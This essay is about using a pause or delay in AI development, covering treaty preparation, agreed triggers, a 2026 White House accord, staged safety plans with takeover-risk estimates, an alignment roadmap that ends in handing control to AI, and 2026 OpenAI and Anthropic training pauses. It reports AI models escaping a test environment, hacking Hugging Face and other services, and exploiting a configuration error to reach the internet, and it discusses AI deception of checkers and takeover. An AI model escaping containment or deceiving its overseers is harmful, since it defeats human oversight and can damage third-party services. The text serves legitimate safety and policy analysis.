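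Writing texts early may still be worthwhile. *Carving up the future*, a forum essay, recommends publishing "seed documents" now, because leaders who negotiate in a hurry will reuse whatever language is available. If AI can soon produce a good draft in seconds, an early text would be useful mainly because officials in several countries had already read it, argued about it and removed the parts they could never accept.

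That kind of preparation matters most when a political opportunity appears suddenly. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (2022) partly credits the end of the Cold War for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which by then had been under discussion for about twenty years. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) contrasts the thorough American preparation for Montreal with that for the 1997 Kyoto climate talks. The United States named its chief negotiator for Kyoto only a couple of months beforehand, which left too little time to consult Congress or even prepare the government's own agencies.

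### Office-holders and their staff

The people in power when a short delay starts will probably still be in power when it ends. A one-year delay starting on a random date would have a one-in-four chance of including an American presidential election. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to act now to put responsible leaders in governments and AI companies. They also suggest raising salaries for experts in AI policy and information security, and changing hiring rules that reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.

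Some people have influence now that they will lose later. Machine learning researchers, for example, could refuse as a group to work for a company or government that crosses certain lines. This threat is strong while employers need them, but it will be nearly empty once AI does most of their work.

Training staff takes years even after governments agree on what the staff should do. After countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, a commission spent four years writing detailed procedures and building the agency that would carry them out. Correcting mistakes is also slow. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stronger inspection rules followed in May 1997, and countries could choose whether to accept them.

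Officials also need permission to use capable AI and some experience of using it. Besides changing their procurement rules, government departments could negotiate confidentiality agreements with developers now to cover future models, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. Ministers and officials should start using AI before a crisis, because they can't gain the experience in the week they need it. AI companies may replace their models several times before then, so officials should practise skills that carry over to new ones, such as asking for the opposing argument and testing a system on questions they know well.

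### The White House commitments

An agreement that needs no ratification can be made much faster. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, also lists an internal team to make sure the controls work.

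Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the companies agreed with government officials to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

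If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors 93 days after signing and minimum standards after 124 days. The United Nations Charter took 120 days after signing just to come into force, and the Montreal Protocol took 473.

The accord could move this quickly because no legislature or rival government had to approve it. It seems to have no legal force, and nothing published by early October gave the government's new AI task force a role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

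The dates are also in an odd order, since the auditors are due a month before the standards. The auditors could spend that month helping to write good standards. But the standards are apparently internal to each company, so a company could also adopt ones it already meets. A company can sign a contract with an audit firm in a day, but the firm may need much longer to learn how to tell whether a frontier model is safe.

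The accord may still save time later because, if the companies keep their promises, some auditors will have had practice before any law requires audits. Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks worked out risk models together. The deadlines have not yet passed, so there is no evidence either way.

Agreement between countries is much further off. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most. At a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva, one speaker called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible", according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. A delay doesn't require all 193 to agree, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force with 46 members, and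 China and France joined only in 1992.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments may find it easier to agree now on what would count as an emergency than to recognise one while it is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance in AI will look too modest to prompt a response. They suggest using the automation of half of machine learning researchers' labour as a trigger, which would give everyone the same moment to act.

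MacAskill has since proposed holding an international convention after such a trigger. The United States would pause frontier AI development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought, which published the proposal, is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

The month also looks very short. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter took two months, although the great powers had settled most of it beforehand. In one month, delegates could finish treaties already years in preparation but could hardly start new ones.

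A treaty can instead specify in advance what triggers its rules. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a threshold based on the computing power used to develop a model. Developers of models above the threshold would have to accept audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause. Countries would ratify these rules beforehand, so the rules would take effect when a model reached the threshold.

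Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every six months, and governments want rules working before it reaches a dangerous level. If they start from nothing and need two years, roughly as long as the Montreal Protocol took, they have to set the trigger for action at one-sixteenth of that level. If they have already ratified the rules and trained the staff, and need only three months, they can set it at about 70%. At one-sixteenth, most voters would see no emergency. Preparation therefore lets governments set the trigger at a point where people are more likely to accept it.

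Someone also has to decide when AI has reached the trigger. Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about whether a fivefold or a 40-fold gain in staff productivity would double the pace of AI progress, so people could dispute even a trigger that sounds precise. MacAskill would let a panel of experts decide, using technical benchmarks as a guide. Before the speedup, people would have to choose the panel, agree on the measure, and make sure companies hand over the data.

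### Tools for forecasting and checking arguments

AI systems that make forecasts or check arguments could improve many decisions at once, which is the main reason MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building them now. AI can write most of the software, but giving people good reason to trust it takes longer.

A forecasting system earns trust by being right about questions that people can settle afterwards. If it predicts events a year ahead, nobody can grade the predictions for a year, however fast the system thinks. Testing it on past events is quicker, but the answers may have been in its training data. And if developers replace their models every six months, each model is replaced before it has a one-year record. That problem would disappear during a halt, when the same model stays in use. People who want officials to rely on AI forecasts should already be collecting questions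 and recording predictions.

People who hold false beliefs rarely consult fact-checkers. Conversation with AI may work better. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short dialogues with GPT-4, which is much older than current models, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. This is encouraging, but a system that can correct false beliefs may also be able to instill them. If people come to fear this, they may stop listening to AI even when it is right.

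### Published rules for AI behaviour

Developers can publish rules, often called a model spec, for how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president's orders. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the system be before it refuses?

An AI instance could invent thousands of such cases overnight and report how a model would act in each. People would still have to choose the behaviour they want. They should do this before officials depend on these systems for advice, because a rule against helping anyone seize power will be easier to adopt while nobody knows whom it will stop.

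Published rules could also make treaties easier. A government that knew how its rival's AI systems would act in almost any situation could better judge how dangerous they were. This works only if someone can verify that the systems follow the rules, so it depends on progress in technical monitoring and alignment.

### Digital minds and space

AI systems may become conscious, or many people may believe that they are. No law protects them, and hardly anyone has worked out what such a law should contain. Rules written for people often fail when a mind can copy itself. For example, if each AI instance had one vote, a system with 300,000 copies would outnumber all the adults in the United States after ten doublings.

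MacAskill and Moorhouse see dangers in both granting and withholding rights for AI systems. Without rights, vast numbers of minds could suffer. Some rights, such as owning property and making contracts, might also give AI systems peaceful ways to get what they want, and so less reason to take power. But rights could also make a takeover easier by giving AI systems more legitimate power to start with.

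For now they mostly want research on which rights would be good and under what conditions. They also suggest a few rules that don't depend on settling what consciousness is. Governments could ban simulating living people without their consent, or require that any mind that might be sentient be able to refuse tasks. AI could help a great deal with the philosophy, but persuading the public to take the question seriously would probably take longer. Companies will also have a commercial reason to train their systems to say that they have no interests of their own.

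Preparing for AI's effects on space law is a smaller job because fairly few experts work in the field. A few well-informed people could explain to most of them how AI might make large-scale mining and settlement in space happen much sooner. An early decision on who may mine asteroids could set a precedent for much larger claims.

### Early agreement or premature rules

People who write rules early know less than people who write them later, but Moorhouse (2026) argues in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* that some agreements are possible only while everyone is uncertain, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. His most important example is a bargain in which the United States and China each promise to share with the loser. He also considers private deals, such as one in which a person who doesn't mind risk insures a more cautious person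 against missing out on future wealth from space.

His main worry about such deals is that people will make them before they are wise enough, and will later realise that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew. He is not concerned about people who lose a fair bet. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with extreme inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small number of insiders became extremely rich.

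Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. People might have to pass a test showing they understand a deal, or agree that a later AI model can cancel it if it was clearly foolish from the start. The simplest is a cap. If Russians had been able to sell only 10% of their vouchers, even the worst bargain would have left them with 90%. He would allow the most promising deals gradually, and is confident that this is better than allowing none.

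Governments can make lasting mistakes too. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that France got its permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council largely because Churchill wanted another European power there, and that France had to be persuaded to accept it. More than eighty years later, France still has the seat and its veto.

One remedy is to give rules an end date. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends that any major new institution lapse unless governments renew it. His model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim agreements. The permanent agreements took effect only in 1973, so even a planned replacement can be slow. According to Moorhouse, short agreements also let whoever is stronger at the renewal demand better terms, and they give everyone a reason to race for strength beforehand.

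A review date may also change little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue. In 1995, many countries without nuclear weapons were disappointed that the nuclear-armed members had not disarmed, but the members still extended the treaty indefinitely.

The Montreal Protocol has a better procedure. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification, but adding new chemicals requires an amendment that countries must ratify. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the members agreed on both kinds of change in London in 1990, and the tighter limits took effect in 1991, a year before the amendment. A later amendment, agreed in October 2016, took more than two years to take effect.

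An AI agreement could use the same method by letting a named body raise or lower a capability ceiling within a range that legislatures had already approved. Legislatures would then have agreed early on how the rules can change, so the first version would not have to be right. They may resist giving up that much control, which would make the initial ratification harder.

The case for acting early seems strongest for rules that postpone a decision or settle who will make it, such as a temporary ban on claiming other stars. It is weakest for rules that permanently give something away. The bargain between the United States and China is the difficult exception, because it divides things up permanently but can't wait.

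### Problems that research may not solve

Some people doubt that research will solve the problems that would remain after alignment, such as misuse of AI, the treatment of digital minds, or a serious and irreversible moral mistake. Philosophers have argued about similar questions for centuries without settling them, so another ten years of papers may not help much. There are also several of these problems, and failing at any one could be disastrous. If there are six, and people have a 50% chance of solving each, the chance of solving all six is less than 2%. At 80% each, it is 26%.

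On this view, people should spend less time on the individual problems and more on working toward a long pause, or on making later AI systems good at philosophy and likely to act on what they find. A weakness of the second option is that nobody knows how to grade philosophical work well enough to train a system on it.

The calculation depends on two assumptions, that people need a full answer to every problem and that progress on one does not help with the others. Institutions that can correct their mistakes weaken both assumptions. A parliament that can revise its law on digital minds every five years doesn't need the right theory of consciousness at the start, and the habit of revising laws would also help it deal with misuse.

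But the pessimists are right that finding an answer does not make anyone act on it. Most moral philosophers who have considered factory farming think it is wrong, yet it continues. A longer pause wouldn't change this by itself, because people who do not care about the welfare of AI systems now may still not care after another ten years.

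## How the length of a delay changes the priorities

A task is worth starting during a delay if people can finish it in time, or if a half-finished version is still useful. In two months, people can write better tests for a model, but they can't ratify a treaty. In ten years they could do both, and also try things that make no sense in a shorter delay, such as finding ways to speed up human thinking.

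### Plans for months, years and a decade

Greenblatt sorts his plans by how much political will exists for slowing down, and therefore how much time is available for safety work.

| Plan | Time | Where the time comes from | Main use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years | Strong international cooperation | Large safety investment and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
| B | One to three years | The US government secures a lead | Focused safety work |
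| C | Two to nine months | The leading company spends its lead | Alignment work and a quick, possibly clumsy handoff |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside a company | Getting safety research out of AI with limited computing power |
| E | None | Nobody makes a dedicated effort | Building political will |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The 68-point difference between Plans A and E doesn't measure the effect of a ten-year delay alone, because a world in which the United States and China cooperate would probably also have more careful companies and better-funded researchers, which would lower the risk even in a short delay.

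Plan A looks by far the safest, but Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. This makes sense if those situations are much more likely, because work that helps only in a ten-year delay is wasted if the leading company gets three months.

The shorter the expected delay, the more of the slow work has to happen before it starts. Clymer's early priorities for a responsible developer are awareness of the risks, readiness to obtain safety research from AI systems, and security. Awareness and security take a long time to build. A company can't install very strong security in a two-month pause, and it can't persuade a government in that time that the danger is real unless officials have already thought about it. Early readiness helps in a different way, by making every later month of safety research by AI systems more valuable.

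The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* applies similar reasoning to a company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. It has four phases:

1. Preparation lasts until AI makes the labour in AI research about three times faster. AI systems are still too weak to be very dangerous, or to speed up safety work much.
2. During mitigation, the company keeps building better models, uses them for safety research, and guards against deliberate deception by them.
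3. The pause begins when the systems are capable enough to take over AI development and safety research, if only people could trust them. The company spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
4. At the handoff, the AI systems take over management of the work, including the job of making their successors safe.

The company must keep part of its lead for the last phase, because the AI systems also need time to proceed carefully. A company with a six-month lead should therefore plan to pause for less than six months. During mitigation and the pause, it should also use AI to gain more time, for instance by improving verification or demonstrating the risks to governments.

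The roadmap concedes that in this position, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. It expects real companies to do worse, by raising capability too quickly and never choosing a moment for the handoff. Control would pass to AI systems anyway as people became too slow to follow events. One alternative it gives is for the company to stop, let its rivals overtake it, and give them whatever safety methods it discovers. Few chief executives would agree to this, and the rivals might ignore the methods.

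A ten-year delay allows a much less hurried plan. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Kokotajlo's aim as replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. According to *Introducing Plan A*, AI near the level of top human experts could supply tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work during the long hold. An extra human researcher would then add almost nothing by running experiments. People would still have to decide what values the systems should have and how far the systems should obey governments. The post treats these as questions for a mixture of research and debate, which billions of AI systems can inform but can't settle on everyone's behalf.

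A long delay without much AI help would call for different priorities. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and what would have to go right in each. They prefer a halt backed by an off switch, which, according to the post, depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. If the halt also switched off most existing AI, researchers would have to do much more of the experimental and engineering work themselves, and they would have years to do it.

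### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The only pauses at leading companies so far have lasted days or weeks. In one case, OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a good use of a short pause because people learned about problems they had not thought to test for.

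In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause that followed in August. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

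OpenAI spent the time strengthening containment and extending its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Many research jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic later stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Evidently, a developer may pause without a written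 promise, and a promise doesn't guarantee a pause because the developer can withdraw it.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how teams of AI agents then tested the company's defences and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days.

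In eleven days, each employee works about eight days, or 64 hours. One AI instance running around the clock at 50 times human speed would do 13,200 hours of work in that time. But according to OpenAI's statement, internal use of its frontier models also resumed on October 1, so during the pause staff had little of that help beyond the agents testing the defences. A company that pauses because it can't contain its AI systems may have to do without them when it has the most safety work to do. Secure systems for AI safety research are therefore worth building in advance, especially if the delay may be short.

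These pauses show that a large company can stop some of its most valuable training and start again within weeks. They also suggest that short pauses suit problems with quick feedback, where an agent finds a flaw, an engineer repairs it, and the agent tries again the same day. Outside checking was slower. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. When they published it, three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

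A two-week pause is poor evidence about longer ones. OpenAI could expect to keep most of its market position through a two-week pause, but might not through a six-month one. The pauses are also limited evidence of whether a company would stop at a trigger agreed in advance. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety framework, but the Hugging Face break-in had happened only the month before. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treated pauses as a normal way to pace development and mentioned holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

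### Whether smarter AI would still help

The roadmap argues for stopping once AI systems are good enough to do all the safety research. It claims that building smarter systems would not speed up the research, because people would have to hold those systems back until they understood the results well enough to be sure of them.

This situation, in which checking limits all useful output, is plausible for research that people judge mainly by thinking about it. Smarter AI can still help by raising the share of results that are valuable. Suppose a team can check 20 results a month. If one in ten is valuable, the team gets two valuable results. If a smarter system raises that share to half, the team gets ten without reading any faster.

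The advantage disappears if the smarter system's work is much harder to check. If each result takes five times as long to check, the team can check only four a month, and half of four is two. The advantage could become a disadvantage, because a dishonest system that is better at research is probably also better at writing convincing errors. So the answer depends on whether the results improve faster than the work of checking them grows. Nobody has measured this for systems near the proposed stopping point.

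The roadmap would allow going further if AI capability were still the main limit on safety research, or if developers had reliable ways to prevent deception in smarter systems. It also makes an exception for formal proofs, since a better system might find proofs that the earlier one could not, and a computer can check them.

If the claim is right, people can make a pause more productive by improving their own understanding. They could train more checkers before the pause and ask AI systems for shorter arguments or for experiments that would expose mistakes. That seems safer than building a smarter system in the hope that it will explain itself better.

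### Pausing early or pausing late

A company with only six months to spare has to decide when to use them. The main argument for waiting is that better AI systems would do more safety research per month. One estimate in the roadmap is that safety research speeds up by the AI research speedup raised to the power 0.6. When AI makes AI research labour 3 times faster, safety research would go about 1.9 times as fast, so a six-month pause would be worth about 12 months of unassisted safety research. Later, when AI makes that labour 15 times faster, safety research would go about 5.1 times as fast, and the same pause would be worth about 30 months.

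Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that researchers learn most from the actual system they are worried about. He expects safety to improve at a moderate rate before AGI, a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Once researchers can study and modify the real system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. He then expects progress to slow again because the easier problems will have been solved. He therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.

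He assumes the burst of progress rather than deriving it from his model. He also places the risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch. But the incidents in July and September involved models in testing or research, so studying a powerful system before its release can be dangerous too.

A late pause is still better if the risk of a catastrophe before it begins is small enough. Suppose an early pause gives a 60% chance of eventually building a safe system, and a late one gives a 75% chance if no catastrophe happens first. The late pause is better only if the risk of a catastrophe before it begins is below 20%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

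A company planning a late pause could also miss the stopping point. If capability doubled every month during an intelligence explosion and measuring it took two months, the company would learn that a model had reached the threshold when its newest model was already four times as capable. Before a late pause, people need tests that give results quickly and an agreement on who can order the stop.

The timing of a pause matters less for tasks with a long lag. A six-month pause delays later systems by six months whether it comes early or late, so treaty negotiators get the same total calendar time. An early pause gives them that time before the most dangerous systems exist, which is an advantage if they have to decide who may build those systems.

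Weak security can also favour slowing down early. If rivals mainly advance by copying leaked models and methods, a leader that slows down will slow its rivals as well and keep most of its lead. A leader whose rivals do their own research has a harder choice. A late pause seems better for a company that can delay for only a few months and whose main problem is technical. Governments that could arrange a delay of several years have much less reason to save all of it for the end.

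### What extra years add

People often assume that the first years of a delay are worth the most, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. That is true of a single problem, but it can be false if people have to solve several. Suppose the chance of having solved a problem after a delay of *x* years is

f = 1 − 2^(−(1 + x/10))

Without a delay, the chance of solving the problem is 50%, and each decade of delay halves the chance of failure. The first decade adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and the second adds 12.5. If people must solve four such problems and the problems are independent, the chance of solving all four is the chance of solving one, raised to the fourth power. The first decade then adds about 25 points and the second about 27.

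The last column of the table covers a different case, in which one group of people divides its time equally among the four problems, so each problem gets a quarter of the extra years.

| Delay | One problem | Four problems, each with its own team | Four problems, one shared team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 11% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% | 17% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 24% |

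Progress on one of four problems is worth little while the other three will probably fail, and becomes more valuable as their odds improve. With *n* problems, an extra year adds most to the chance of solving them all when the chance of failing at each has fallen to 1/*n*. For four problems, this is 25%, which is reached after ten years, while for eight problems it takes twenty years to reach 1/*n*. With one or two problems, each extra year adds less than the one before.

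This affects how to use a short delay. With four problems, one year of research by four teams raises the chance of success from 6.3% to 8.1%, while a ten-year delay would raise it by 25 points. The same people would do better to spend the year making a ten-year delay more likely if they could raise its probability by more than about seven points. For a single problem, the threshold is about 13 points.

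During a long delay, people should also keep moving to the problems that are furthest behind. Raising one problem's chance of being solved from 50% to 75% makes overall success 1.5 times as likely, while raising another's from 75% to 87.5% makes it only 1.17 times as likely. The last column of the table shows how much is lost if the same few experts have to work on everything. Training a second group of experts early in the delay could be worth more than anything the first group could discover in the same time.

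The formula is an illustration, and it optimistically assumes that enough research will solve any problem. If one of the four can't be solved, spending more time on the others won't help. The problems may also overlap. If better tests would help with all four, they behave more like one problem, and the early years are again worth the most.

### The costs of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so delaying it would mean losing people it could have saved, even if nothing else goes wrong. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

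His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, the death rate could fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

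or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice that hardly anyone faces, because most supporters of a delay want to wait only until the risk is lower. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. In his model, each person has a one-in-40 chance of dying during a year's wait. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, to 45%. Someone's chance of living until the launch and surviving it rises from 50% to 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, the same proportional progress cuts it to 18%. The chance is then 0.975 × 0.82, which is almost exactly the same as the 80% chance without waiting.

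The next table repeats this calculation until waiting another year no longer helps. It uses Bostrom's life expectancies and counts every future year of life equally.

| Risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
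| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress often makes it pointless. People who speed up safety research may therefore justify either a longer delay or a shorter one.

Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths. The current figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is one person in 130. His rate gives the right average life expectancy, but most people alive today would die later than it implies. At the current death rate, waiting a year when the risk is 20% raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 81.4%, so the choice between waiting and not waiting is no longer close. In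 a long delay, the share of today's population dying each year would grow as that population aged.

He deliberately leaves out future generations. He notes that his earlier work showed that, if they count, a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a much longer delay. Even when only people now alive count, the wait in the model is longer if they care less about distant years or dislike gambling the life they have for a much longer one, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a delay that seems sensible to a healthy 30-year-old may seem too long to someone of 80.

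The harm from a delay also depends on what existing AI does in the meantime. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then do them less harm than a ten-year wait does now. He doubts that AI would reduce deaths quickly, because medical trials have long lags. People therefore have good reason to spend time running more trials and getting treatments to patients during a delay of ten years or more, but that work would hardly change the harm from a three-month delay.

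A delay may cost the economy less than people fear. In an interview summarised by Reed, the guest argued that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if all new training stopped. That seems right for a delay of a few years, but it depends on the existing models staying available, and a strict halt might involve switching them off.

*Introducing Plan A* gives reasons besides the risk from hidden chips not to wait too long. Better hardware and methods could eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system, and nobody could verify that this wasn't happening. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible while people wait. The post's main concern is that the agreement itself will collapse, noting that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years.

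If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10% a year, the chance would be 35%. A ten-year plan that produces all its results in the final year is therefore risky, however good those results would be, and people with such a long plan should aim to have something useful after two years. They might begin with better tests and a basic method for overseeing AI research, while also working on a complete theory of alignment.

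### Making people faster

A long enough delay might let people reduce the speed gap by making human thought faster. The roadmap describes whole brain emulation as the most promising way to do this. An emulated researcher running all day at 50 times human speed would have the same 219 working years per calendar year as an AI instance, and so could read everything that one instance wrote.

The roadmap's low-confidence guess is that emulation might arrive three to five years after powerful AI systems do, given an enormous amount of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. Emulation would therefore take too long for a pause of a few months, and probably for a delay of one to three years. If a ten-year delay began when such AI systems arrived, a four-year project started immediately would leave six years to benefit from emulation, but the same project started five years later would leave only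 one year.

Drugs or implants that improved adult brains are even more speculative, and they would do less to close the speed gap. Someone who thought twice as fast as normal would still be 25 times slower than an AI system that thinks 50 times faster than humans. Better judgement could be worth more than the extra speed, since people would mainly be choosing research directions and deciding which results to trust.

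Genetic enhancement takes the longest to produce results. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world to superintelligence. Even if scientists knew how to do this today, the children would need at least 20 years to grow up and learn the field. The idea makes sense only for people who expect a delay of several decades and doubt that ordinary researchers could solve alignment in that time.

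Emulation would also bring dangers. Research on copying the brain might help someone build more powerful AI before the copies worked. An emulated person running continuously at 50 times human speed would live through 500 years in a decade, and might not keep the values that made people trust them. Making thousands of copies of one trusted researcher would give that person a great deal of power, and the copies would tend to miss the same mistakes.

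AI systems could do much of the laboratory planning and data analysis for brain emulation, so most of this work can wait for them. According to the roadmap, it is unclear how anyone would tell whether emulation was promising enough to justify the expense. Working out what evidence would settle that is a small job for a few neuroscientists, but they would have to do it near the start of a ten-year delay for the answer to be useful.

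## Ranking the candidates when the dates are unknown

The best use of people's time depends on how long a delay lasts. But someone choosing a job or making a grant today has to rank the candidates without knowing when a delay will start, when it will end, or when AI systems will be able to take over the work.

### A range of 3 to 100 years

Toby Ord, who analysed the timing of work on existential risks in 2014, returned to the subject in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on either side.

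He has two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow range has to believe that many of them are badly wrong. Second, most of these people have wide ranges themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is known for expecting powerful AI soon, and at the time he considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything. Yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then, and his 80% range ended after 2050.

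Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will take it as permission to assume the most convenient date. He compares the minister's position to that of a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano may erupt within a year or may not erupt for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start digging channels to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the ten years if it gets them.

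Founding a research field, building an organisation and rising through a government department all take years to produce results. Ord's own example is writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

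His evidence that slow projects can have very large benefits is weaker. He cites Giving What We Can, a charity pledge that he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 and that more than 10,000 people have joined, and the field of AI governance, which hardly existed ten years ago. Both are successes, and we rarely hear about the organisations that folded after three years, so these examples don't show how often slow projects succeed.

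### The case for planning on 2027

Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself. Three months earlier, all of their model's forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

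Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shifts strongly towards earlier dates. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Rodriguez, in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, concludes that people who share these expectations should leave other work, even very good work, for AI safety, because next year could be the last in which most people can make a difference.

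Others have changed their forecasts less. In a debate described in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to simply extrapolate from benchmarks, although his comparison of growth rates at OpenAI covers only June to October. Todd (2026), however, in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress.

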